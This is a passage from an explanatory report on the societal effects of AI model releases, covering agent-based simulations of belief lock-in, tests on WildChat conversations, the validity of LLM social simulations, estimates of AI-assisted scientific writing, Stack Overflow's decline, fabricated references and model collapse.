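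## Agent-based simulation: the lock-in model and its test on real chats

The persuasion trials measured each person's change of mind separately. But someone who changes their mind may then persuade a friend, and an AI company may train its next model on the conversation that changed that person's mind. Researchers can study these knock-on effects with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which many simulated individuals, called agents, influence one another. The researchers then look for patterns across the whole population.

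Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, compare agent-based simulation to a flock of starlings, which moves as one without a leader, each bird responding only to its neighbours. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, an early social example, neighbourhoods become segregated although every household follows the same simple rule. Researchers used to write such rules by hand. Since about 2023, many have instead used a language model to play each agent, so that agents can read, argue and remember in ordinary language.

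In principle, a company could simulate the same society twice, once with its current model and once with the candidate, and see whether the simulated people end up thinking differently. The most relevant attempt so far simulates a model and its users continually learning from each other.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a certain diet works, and the company trains the chatbot's next version on that conversation, among many others. The new version then tells the user that the diet works. The user takes this as an independent opinion and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects what they said earlier. The company then trains the next version on the user's more confident messages, and the cycle repeats.

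*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could lead to "lock-in", in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In its mathematical model, *N* agents (one AI and *N* − 1 people) try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines everyone's latest beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines that with their own measurements. People influence one another only through the AI.

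Two trust values control the loop:

- *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, which represents how strongly the company trains it on users' preferences.
- *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's belief.

A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means trusting its belief as much as one's own. If *p* is the confidence that comes from an agent's own measurements, and *q* is its total confidence, then in each round

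$$q_{\text{AI}} = p + (N-1)\lambda_1\, q_{\text{person}} \qquad q_{\text{person}} = p + \lambda_2\, q_{\text{AI}}$$

where the *q* on the right of each equation comes from the round before. A belief that leaves the AI therefore reaches *N* − 1 people, who each give it weight *λ*₂, and then returns from each of them with weight *λ*₁. One round trip multiplies its weight by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, and the threshold is

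$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that at or below the threshold, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the probability of that is zero.

### The case of 100 people

With *N* = 101, there are 100 people and one AI. If the two trust values are equal, the threshold is 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

| Both trust values | Effect of one round trip | Weight of one piece of evidence after ten round trips | Long-run estimate |
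|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | × 0.81 | 0.12 | Correct |
| 0.10 | × 1.00 | 1 | Correct |
| 0.11 | × 1.21 | 6.7 | Wrong |

At 0.09, each echo is 0.81 times as strong as the last. The original evidence and its echoes add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, so people count the same evidence about five times and become overconfident. But this inflates old and new evidence alike, and the estimate still approaches the truth. At 0.11, old evidence gains 21% with each round trip, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate and soon have almost no effect on the estimate. Everyone becomes certain of an estimate based almost entirely on the early measurements, whether or not it is accurate.

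Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, because each side needs to give the other only a tenth of the trust it gives itself. It may be harder to meet for a real chatbot. The product (*N* − 1)*λ*₁ is the total weight the AI gives its users, and with 100 million users it can't give much to each. If the total came to 1, people would have to trust the AI more than themselves to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, and they don't estimate either value for a real product.

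The theorem also shows that the final belief will be wrong, but not by how much. In the 0.11 case, the same equations imply that the group's final error would typically be at most about 3% of the error in a single measurement, which would hardly matter. It is this small because the early errors of 100 people largely cancel. The danger would be much greater if people started with the same mistake, but the model assumes that their errors are independent. The model also leaves out things that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and knowledge the AI gets from sources other than its users.

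### 100 simulated people and an authority

To see what the loop might look like in words, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people. They took the starting beliefs from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as a failure for not stepping down.

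In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", which the same model also played. The authority had only read and summarised all the agents' beliefs, but the agents' instructions presented it as an expert and specified how far to trust it. The agents then rewrote their own beliefs, and another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

The agents converged on all four topics. On Ginsburg's legacy, they started in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. On the other topics, they also ended near 0.1 or 0.9, and the result held across eight runs. Some agents switched sides completely. Others made their statements vaguer, and how often this happened depended on the language model.

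This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the setup made agreement likely. The 100 agents were copies of one model, received no new evidence, and heard only from an authority they had been told to trust. The extreme endpoints are also puzzling, because an authority that averaged two balanced camps would have produced a consensus near 0.5. Something else must have pushed the agents to one side, perhaps the model's own leanings.

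A simpler simulation suggests that the loop can reduce variety without any of these instructions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models 100 authors, each described by ten numbers for features of their writing. Diversity fell whenever the authors used a shared model, but it fell faster and further when the model kept learning from their text. Personalisation preserved more diversity. After 200 steps, diversity was 0.171 when the model learned only from each author's own writing, compared with 0.057 when it learned only from the group.

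Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation, which they think would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both views can be right, because a population can stay varied while each person becomes more set in their views. But with one person and one AI, the threshold for lock-in becomes *λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself to cross it.

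### Looking for lock-in in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, the public collection of conversations that outside auditors can use to forecast a model's faults. Their version had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, where many conversations start with the same text.

The chats don't show people's beliefs directly, so the test measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages. Language models extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged them in a tree that branches from broad groups into specific concepts. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

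To measure diversity, take two concepts at random and find the smallest branch that contains both. Two closely related concepts share a small branch, while two unrelated ones may have only the whole tree in common. If |*T*| is the number of concepts in the tree and |*T*<sub>uv</sub>| is the number in the smallest branch containing concepts *u* and *v*, then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{\log\big(\text{average of } |T|/|T_{uv}|\big)}{\log |T|}$$

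The result is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts where every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, the result is 0.5.

The first test was whether diversity fell over the year. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo (both *p* < 0.05). When the analysis included all kinds of concepts, diversity fell for both models.

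The second test used the dates when the WildChat site switched to a new version of a model. If the new version had learned from more recent human data, diversity should start to fall faster at that point. The researchers fitted one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly. The method assumes that most other influences change gradually and so would not cause a sudden change in slope on that day.

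The slope of the main diversity measure fell at all three model switches (*p* < 0.05 each time). The evidence was strong for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and other measures of diversity supported it. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, only two of six measures showed a significant fall, and one pointed to a rise (*p* = 0.06). These tests detect a change in slope, which can be statistically significant even if the loss of diversity is small.

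### The same users before and after an update

A third analysis followed the most active 1% of users and compared their messages before and after each update, controlling for time, language and other differences. All six measures moved toward less diversity, but only two of the changes were significant. On those two, each update lowered diversity by about 0.1, apparently in standard deviations, and the *p*-values imply 95% confidence intervals from about −0.2 to −0.01. The change in the main measure was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07, from 181 users).

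Diversity also rose in some groups. Besides the upward trend for GPT-3.5 Turbo, less active users tended to raise a wider range of ideas the more they used the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more things to do with it, and that people who find its answers dull may leave, so that those who stay have varied interests.

Even a real drop in diversity at each update wouldn't show that the loop caused it. A new version also differs from the old one in style, reply length and what it refuses to discuss. Many of a user's messages respond to what the chatbot has just written, so a model with a narrower range of answers would immediately get a narrower range of follow-up questions. That could happen even if the model had learned nothing from its users and nobody had changed their beliefs.

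Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own products and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. To isolate the loop, a company would have to train two versions that differed only in whether they had learned from recent conversations, and give them to randomly chosen groups. Randomising who gets the new version would instead test the combined effect of everything that changed in the update.

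### A change in who was using WildChat

A population can become less varied without any individual changing. If a site's regular users discuss many subjects and a wave of newcomers wants help with one kind of story, the average conversation will cover fewer ideas even though the regulars haven't changed.

There is good evidence that this kind of change is common. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. As a group, users began to write more complex messages and attempt more demanding tasks. But individual users changed only slightly, about a third as much as the population. Most of the trend came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

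WildChat is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its contributors reached it through Hugging Face, a platform used mainly by AI developers, and had to agree to share their conversations, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) explains. Qiu and colleagues describe the data as free of self-selection bias, which is hard to reconcile with how it was collected. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. Their requests also changed between spring 2023 and late summer 2024, with the share of conversations devoted to generating text rising from 22.8% to 55.3% and the share devoted to simple factual questions falling from 32.2% to 16.6%.

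A gradual shift of this kind could explain the year-long rises and falls in diversity. It is a weaker explanation for a sudden change in trend on the day of an update, unless the new version attracted or drove away a particular group. Comparing the same users before and after an update best addresses that possibility, but this comparison gave the weakest results. It may also treat different people as one user, because WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share.

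### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

The WildChat test can't settle whether the loop exists, so the case for it depends largely on how far the simulation can be trusted. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models as interacting agents. Of these, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment to show that the simulation was realistic, and 15 relied on nothing else. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) describes the 22 as relying on "believability", meaning that people or language models judged whether the behaviour seemed human.

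That description is a little too harsh, because the subjective category also includes studies that compared their results with well-known social patterns, such as the formation of echo chambers. But this is weak evidence too, because the language model was probably trained on research about echo chambers and may be reproducing it. About half of the 35 studies made some objective comparison, for example with real posts on Twitter or Reddit. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts could be slightly off.

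A simulation can look convincing and still be wrong about what would happen after a change. Zhao, Pham and Vincent point out that a barometer can predict the weather without causing it. Similarly, a simulation might reproduce today's polarisation for reasons unrelated to why real people are polarised. It would then be a poor guide to the effects of releasing a new model, because those effects depend on what actually causes polarisation.

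Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which compared their agents with humans. All 14 checked whether the agents' average matched the human one, but only nine checked how much the agents varied, and seven of those found less variation than among people. In an experiment where players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers but rarely gave the less common ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the low variation to training, which rewards a model for predicting typical text.

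This is a serious flaw for studying lock-in, because the simulation is meant to measure diversity. Agents that start too alike have less diversity to lose, while agents that give in too easily lose it too quickly. A study of simulated social networks found that its agents were more prone to conformity than people are. Because the two errors have opposite effects, a company could not be sure whether its simulation exaggerated the loss.

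Giving each agent a more detailed biography may not help much. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 questions from WildChat to seven models. Giving the model a one-line occupation, such as schoolteacher, produced most of the gain in opinion diversity. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably increase diversity further, and reduced it for some models. Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had little effect. These results concern how many different opinions the models expressed, and a wide range of opinions can still match a real population's poorly.

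### One persona in three formats

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results hold after small changes in how a simulation is built. The first experiment used ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

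Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants as many points as possible. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each condition 30 times. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph. The effect of this change depended heavily on the model.

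| Model playing the agents | Difference in cooperation between formats, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 |

Changing the layout of a prompt could make a society of GPT-5.2 agents cooperative or selfish, but a researcher who used only DeepSeek V3.2 would conclude that format was unimportant. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation. How the agents' memories were presented made little difference.

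The second experiment placed 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation in a social network, where they could post, repost and reply for 15 rounds. When the starting network contained slightly more links between agents who agreed, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised that share from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the agents remembered or how often they were active had no significant effect.

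Ye and colleagues distinguish these results from the effect of the persona's format. Real social networks differ in who is linked to whom, so a good simulation should respond to that, and researchers should say which kind of network a finding applies to. But a real person's selfishness doesn't depend on whether their description is in bullet points, so a result that depends on formatting reflects how the researcher built the simulation and is weak evidence about society.

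Ye and colleagues want stronger claims to get more checking. An exploratory study might need only a few different prompts and models, while a claim about the effects of a policy needs the most demanding tests, as would a decision to release a model. They agree that every method is sensitive to some choices, including surveys of real people, but say that simulation with language models lacks the routine checks other fields have developed for this.

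### Exploring, ranking and forecasting

Defenders of simulation usually claim only that it can suggest effects nobody had thought to look for, which researchers can then test on people. They don't usually claim that it forecasts accurately. The lock-in simulation, for example, led Qiu and colleagues to use the loss of diversity in WildChat as an early sign of lock-in. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, accept this use if the pattern persists when the prompt and model change. They also see value in simulations for games and training exercises. To explain causes, they would give language models only limited roles inside simulations with explicit rules. They think the method can't support precise forecasts, such as an election result or the exact effect of a policy.

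As with OpenAI's replays of the same traffic with two models, a simulation can rank two models correctly even when its estimates for both are wrong, but only if the error is the same for both. In the Oxford medical trial, simulated patients were little help in predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. Ye and colleagues' results also give reason for doubt, because an arbitrary choice of format could affect one simulated society much more than the other.

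The defenders' best evidence comes from surveys. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which GPT-3 received the profiles of thousands of real survey respondents and closely reproduced the relationships between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. In a later study, ChatGPT also came close to average opinions, but its answers varied too little and sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from the real survey. *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It argues that predicting people's behaviour is valuable enough to justify working out a rigorous method, but warns that researchers could easily read too much into noise.

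Even perfectly matching survey results would validate only part of an agent-based simulation. Survey respondents answer separately, so a match shows that the agents start with realistic views, but not that they influence one another as people do. Modeling that influence is the reason to use an agent-based simulation.

### Simulation in release decisions

There appears to be no documented case of a company using an agent-based simulation to decide whether to release a chatbot. The checks OpenAI has described, from A/B tests to replayed conversations, treat each user separately. In 2020, Meta's engineers described a simulation of Facebook in which bots imitate scammers and other users on the platform's own software, hidden from real users. It tests a social network's features, and a chatbot's influence on beliefs is much harder to imitate. Simulated people are already a commercial product,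 though. Yao cites Synthetic Users, which interviews artificial participants, and Simile, which builds simulations from individual agents and their interactions.

A company could first try the method on an old release and check whether the simulation would have predicted what followed. But Wu and colleagues warn that a language model's training data may include the outcomes of past events, and that the model can often identify those events even after researchers remove names and dates. News from 2025 would include coverage of the sycophantic GPT-4o, so a model trained on it could reproduce the public's reaction without predicting it. A fair test would need an outcome that the company had never published, or a forecast that it recorded before the release.

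## Content ecology: machine-written text in the public record after ChatGPT

Published text is some of the only evidence anyone can use to check what followed a model release, because archives keep dated copies. Researchers have studied scientific papers most closely, since archives hold millions from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

### Estimating AI's share from word counts

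Nobody can reliably tell whether a model helped to write one particular abstract. Estimating the share across thousands of abstracts is easier, because language models overuse certain words. "Delve", "underscore" and "intricate" were rare in papers before ChatGPT and then spread through unrelated fields at once. If researchers know how often people and models each use such a word, they can work out the mix:

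$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{observed frequency} - \text{human frequency}}{\text{AI frequency} - \text{human frequency}}$$

Suppose people use a word twice per 10,000 abstracts, AI-assisted abstracts use it 50 times, and the current literature uses it eight times. The share of AI-assisted abstracts is then

$$\frac{8 - 2}{50 - 2} = 12.5\%$$

Researchers can directly count only the observed frequency. They usually estimate the human frequency by extending the trend from before ChatGPT. They can estimate the AI frequency by having a model rewrite old abstracts and counting the words in the results, as *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) did with GPT-3.5. The answer then depends on the model and the instructions. Two studies that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35% and 18%.

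In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate the minimum share of papers written with AI assistance, without measuring how often AI uses a given word. They count the share of papers that contain the word at least once, and assume that every AI-assisted paper contains it. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend would have given 33%, so AI had a part in at least 17/67, or 25%, of them.

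For a rare word, the minimum is too low to be useful; in the invented example, it would be 0.06%. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore pool enough words that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. On simulated data, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

### Estimates by year and field

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) used an earlier version of the word-counting approach and concluded that models had processed at least 10% of 2024's biomedical abstracts. Newer estimates are much higher. The biomedical figures below come from Holzwarth and colleagues, the astronomy figures from Saad and Ting's *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), and the engineering figures from *Have Large Language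 Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026), which describes its figures as conservative.

| Field | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Biomedicine, full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Astronomy, full papers | – | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |
| Civil and environmental engineering, abstracts | – | 11.9% | 18.8% | – |

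These shares include every paper in which a model had some part in the writing, even if it only tidied the grammar of one section, so they are very different from the share of text that models wrote. Holzwarth and colleagues instead took a random 255-word passage from each biomedical paper, and about 40% of the passages showed signs of AI in December 2025. Passages from Discussion sections showed these signs about twice as often as passages from Methods sections.

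Few authors disclose that they used AI to help with writing. Saad and Ting found a declaration of AI use in 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025, or one for every 66 papers with traces of AI. Almost all of these declarations gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose.

### Why the estimates could be wrong

People may start using the words in their own writing. If authors who read a lot of AI-assisted prose come to use the word in the example four times per 10,000 abstracts, the true share is 8.7%, but a researcher who still assumes two will estimate 12.5%. Authors can also avoid a word once it becomes notorious, which makes the estimate too low. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct editing by models, but nobody can now observe how scientists would write if language models didn't exist. Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about this, and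 their estimate for 2025 ranged from 54% to 80%.

The AI frequency also changes over time. "Delve" became less common in astronomy papers after mid-2024, while "underscore" was still rising in 2026. Overall, AI-assisted papers used the telltale words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023 but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. If the AI frequency in the example had dropped from 50 to 20, the same eight uses would imply a share of 33%.

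Saad and Ting allow for this by tracking the words in 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a model. This works only if authors who used a model without declaring it write the same way. If declared users write the telltale words twice as often as undeclared users, the 2025 estimate should be 22 percentage points higher.

Document length can also distort the estimates, because a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word, and astronomy papers grew by about 40% between 2015 and 2025. When Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to full astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it gave an estimate of 51% AI-assisted papers, when the correct figure for those words is zero. The 89% figure for full biomedical papers therefore deserves some caution. The estimates from 255-word passages don't have this problem, and they also rise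 steeply every year.

### What a company could have measured in advance

A company can easily measure a model's word choices before release by having it rewrite a few thousand old abstracts and comparing how often each word appears before and after. It should also look for words that become rarer, since Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, found that models seem to avoid "thus" and "moreover". The comparison should include word length and readability too. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), a study of more than 600,000 abstracts, found that longer words and lower readability scores became increasingly common across fields after 2022, although other changes in how scientists write may have contributed.

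Rearranging the mixture formula turns these habits into a forecast:

$$\text{future frequency} = \text{human frequency} + \text{share} \times (\text{AI frequency} - \text{human frequency})$$

With the numbers from the example, the word would appear about 7 times per 10,000 abstracts if a tenth of authors used the model, and about 45 times if nine-tenths did. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI could have measured the word's rate in model-written abstracts, 50 per 10,000, but it could not have learned from the model what share of authors would use it, because that depends on the writers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea in 2025 were AI-assisted, compared with 28% from the UK. Testing the models would not have shown that difference, which probably has a lot to do with how many authors were writing in a second language.

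This kind of forecast is more promising for an update, because the company already has some idea how many people use its model for writing. Suppose half of all abstracts are AI-assisted, and the word appears 50 times per 10,000 abstracts written with the current version, 20 times with the new version, and 2 times without AI. If adoption stays the same and everyone switches to the new version, the word's overall frequency should fall from 26 to 11 per 10,000 abstracts.

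Such a forecast would be difficult to check. Papers appear months after drafting, so those published in one month reflect several versions of several companies' models. Most of the estimates here compare later papers with the literature before ChatGPT, so they combine the effects of the technology's arrival with those of every update and rival product since, and a particular change can't be linked to a particular version.

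### How varied a model's answers are

The range of claims a model makes is also measurable before release. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked each about 155 topics in 200 different ways, broke the answers into 70 million individual claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a model's claims that fall into group *i*, its epistemic diversity is

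$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This is the effective number of different claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, it scores about 1.2.

The diversity of models' answers mostly rose from one version to the next, except in Alibaba's Qwen models. This was better than many researchers expected, and it differs from the loss of variety that Qiu and colleagues found in some users' own messages after model updates. But the top 40 Google results for a topic were still more diverse than any model's answers, with an average score of 3,110 compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. Giving models web pages to draw on made their answers considerably more diverse. The models' claims about other countries' history and public figures often matched English Wikipedia better than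 the Wikipedia in the local language.

Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves. The measure may also favour smaller models because it counts false claims along with true ones, so a model that invents facts can score well. A company that used the score to choose between versions would also have to check accuracy.

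The score also describes what a model says across 200 differently worded requests, but most people ask only once. Here too, the variety readers encounter depends on adoption, specifically how many of them rely on the same model and whether they also use other sources.

### Questions that moved out of public view

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives the number of new questions per month, excluding those since deleted.

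| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT, so some of the later decline would have happened anyway. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with four similar platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, and estimated that the release had reduced posting by 15.6% within about six months. A later version of the study put the reduction at 25%, and another team estimated 14%.

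Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, give a reason to be careful with such estimates. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice with 90 hobby communities, and found no decline in advice-seeking after the release. They repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. These tests often produced apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates.

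Drift of this kind could explain much of a 15% difference over six months, but not the whole decline since 2022. From the peak to ChatGPT's release, the number of questions asked on Stack Overflow fell by about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026, but it received 969. By then programmers also had coding agents and several companies' chatbots, so the fall is an effect of the technology as a whole and is weak evidence about the effect of any one release.

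The simplest questions disappeared fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the sample before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar split in an earlier period, when questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% and questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

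Advanced questions made up a rising share of the total even as their number fell. If Han and colleagues' percentages held across the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to 2,200, and basic ones from about 37,000 to 280.

Before the release, OpenAI could have discovered that its model answered common programming questions well, and perhaps guessed which kinds of question people would stop posting first. It would have been much harder to predict how far posting would fall, because that also depended on whether people trusted the answers and whether the remaining volunteers stayed. According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow says its knowledge is still there and people have only changed how they get to it. That is true of the old answers, but when someone solves a new problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the solution, and other companies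 can't train their models on it.

### Better models and more fabricated references

Fabricated references are the clearest example of a harmful behaviour that developers can measure before release. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. The models invented between 10.2% and 98.4% of the references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and it invented 21.3% of the references it did supply.

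This test can compare an update with the version it replaces. In a 2023 experiment cited in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. But the *Lancet* audit found that fabricated references became more common in published papers. By the figures in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference was about six times as high in 2025 as in 2023, and ten times as high by early 2026. A forecast based on the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have predicted a decrease.

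Published fabrications depend on three things:

$$\text{fabrications published} = \text{references requested} \times \text{fabrication rate} \times \text{share nobody catches}$$

Suppose the fabrication rate in real use fell by as much as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to about a third. For the number of affected papers to rise tenfold, the other two factors together must have grown about thirtyfold. (This is only a rough illustration, because authors use many different models and the audit counted papers rather than references.)

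The timing also suggests that how people used the models mattered more than the first release. Zhao and colleagues found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared and well after authors had started using it to polish their prose. They suspect that the rise accelerated because of search features and research assistants, which find and insert references automatically. If so, changes to the product did more damage than the original model, even though the models were improving. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) is consistent with this. Across ten models, not one of 3,030 answers contained a formal reference unless the user had asked for one, so a feature that routinely requests references gives models many more chances to invent them.

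Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists. These rates are far below those in laboratory tests, because authors find most of their references without a language model and delete some of the false ones. For their 2025 total, Zhao and colleagues assume that August's trend continued to the end of the year.

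Checking references by hand turns up fewer fabricated ones than automated searches might suggest. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined suspicious references in computing education papers and found that most were real works with garbled details. It still confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, and at one 2026 conference 2.3% of papers had at least one.

Comparing the references that different models give catches many fabrications, because models rarely invent the same one. In the audit of ten models, 16.5% of all references were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. Correlated errors are less of a problem for references than for medical questions, where they can make a second opinion unreliable.

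Fabricated references have also appeared in court filings. Zhao and colleagues cite several reports, including one from April 2026 in which a top law firm said that AI hallucinations had created errors in a filing. They give no rate for filings, but argue that such errors are probably more common in fields that lack science's indexes and layers of review. That seems more plausible for other factual claims in a filing than for citations of earlier cases, which opposing lawyers can look up and have a strong incentive to check.

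### When models train on their own output

Model-written text in papers and web pages can also affect later models that train on it. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on their own output.

Rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase appears once in every 1,000 human texts, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

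$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If the phrase is missing from the texts a successor trains on, the successor can't learn it or pass it on. If each successor trains only on the previous model's 1,000 texts, the chance that the phrase is gone after ten rounds is about 84%. Real models also introduce errors, which their successors learn.

This assumes that each new batch replaces all earlier text. In practice, developers can keep the human text and add to it, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose each model estimates the average length of a sentence from a batch of text, and sampling one batch produces an expected squared error of *e*². If each model learns only from the batch its predecessor wrote, a new error is added every time, and after *t* rounds the total is

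$$t \times e^2$$

Now suppose every batch stays in the training data, including the first, which people wrote. In round *t*, the newest batch is only 1/*t* of the data, so its error counts for only 1/*t* as much, or 1/*t*² when squared. The total is

$$e^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right)$$

which never exceeds 1.65*e*², however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, replacing the data gives a squared error of 100*e*², and accumulating it gives 1.63*e*².

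Real language is far more complicated than an average, but the example shows why collapse isn't inevitable. Old human text keeps anchoring the estimate, but it can't provide information about anything new. A developer can keep every Stack Overflow answer from before 2022 and still have very few human answers about software that came out in 2026.

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (December 2025) asked whether having several different models helps. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, training each copy on a different part. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round of training. After each round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

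At first, the single model did best because it was trained on all the data, but its predictions then rapidly got worse. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved over time. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best. Text that adds nothing new for the model that wrote it can still be informative to a model trained on different data.

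With a larger model, the single copy collapsed more severely, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round reduced the damage, especially for the single copy, but hardly changed the best number of models.

The models in this experiment had 125 to 350 million parameters, while leading models probably have trillions. After the first round, at least 90% of the training text was machine-written, whereas Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated or AI-edited text on roughly 24% of web pages. The experiment therefore can't show how soon collapse would affect a real chatbot, if at all. It does show how a test before release could favour the wrong choice. A developer who compared the options after one round would have picked the single model, which was the best then but later became the worst.

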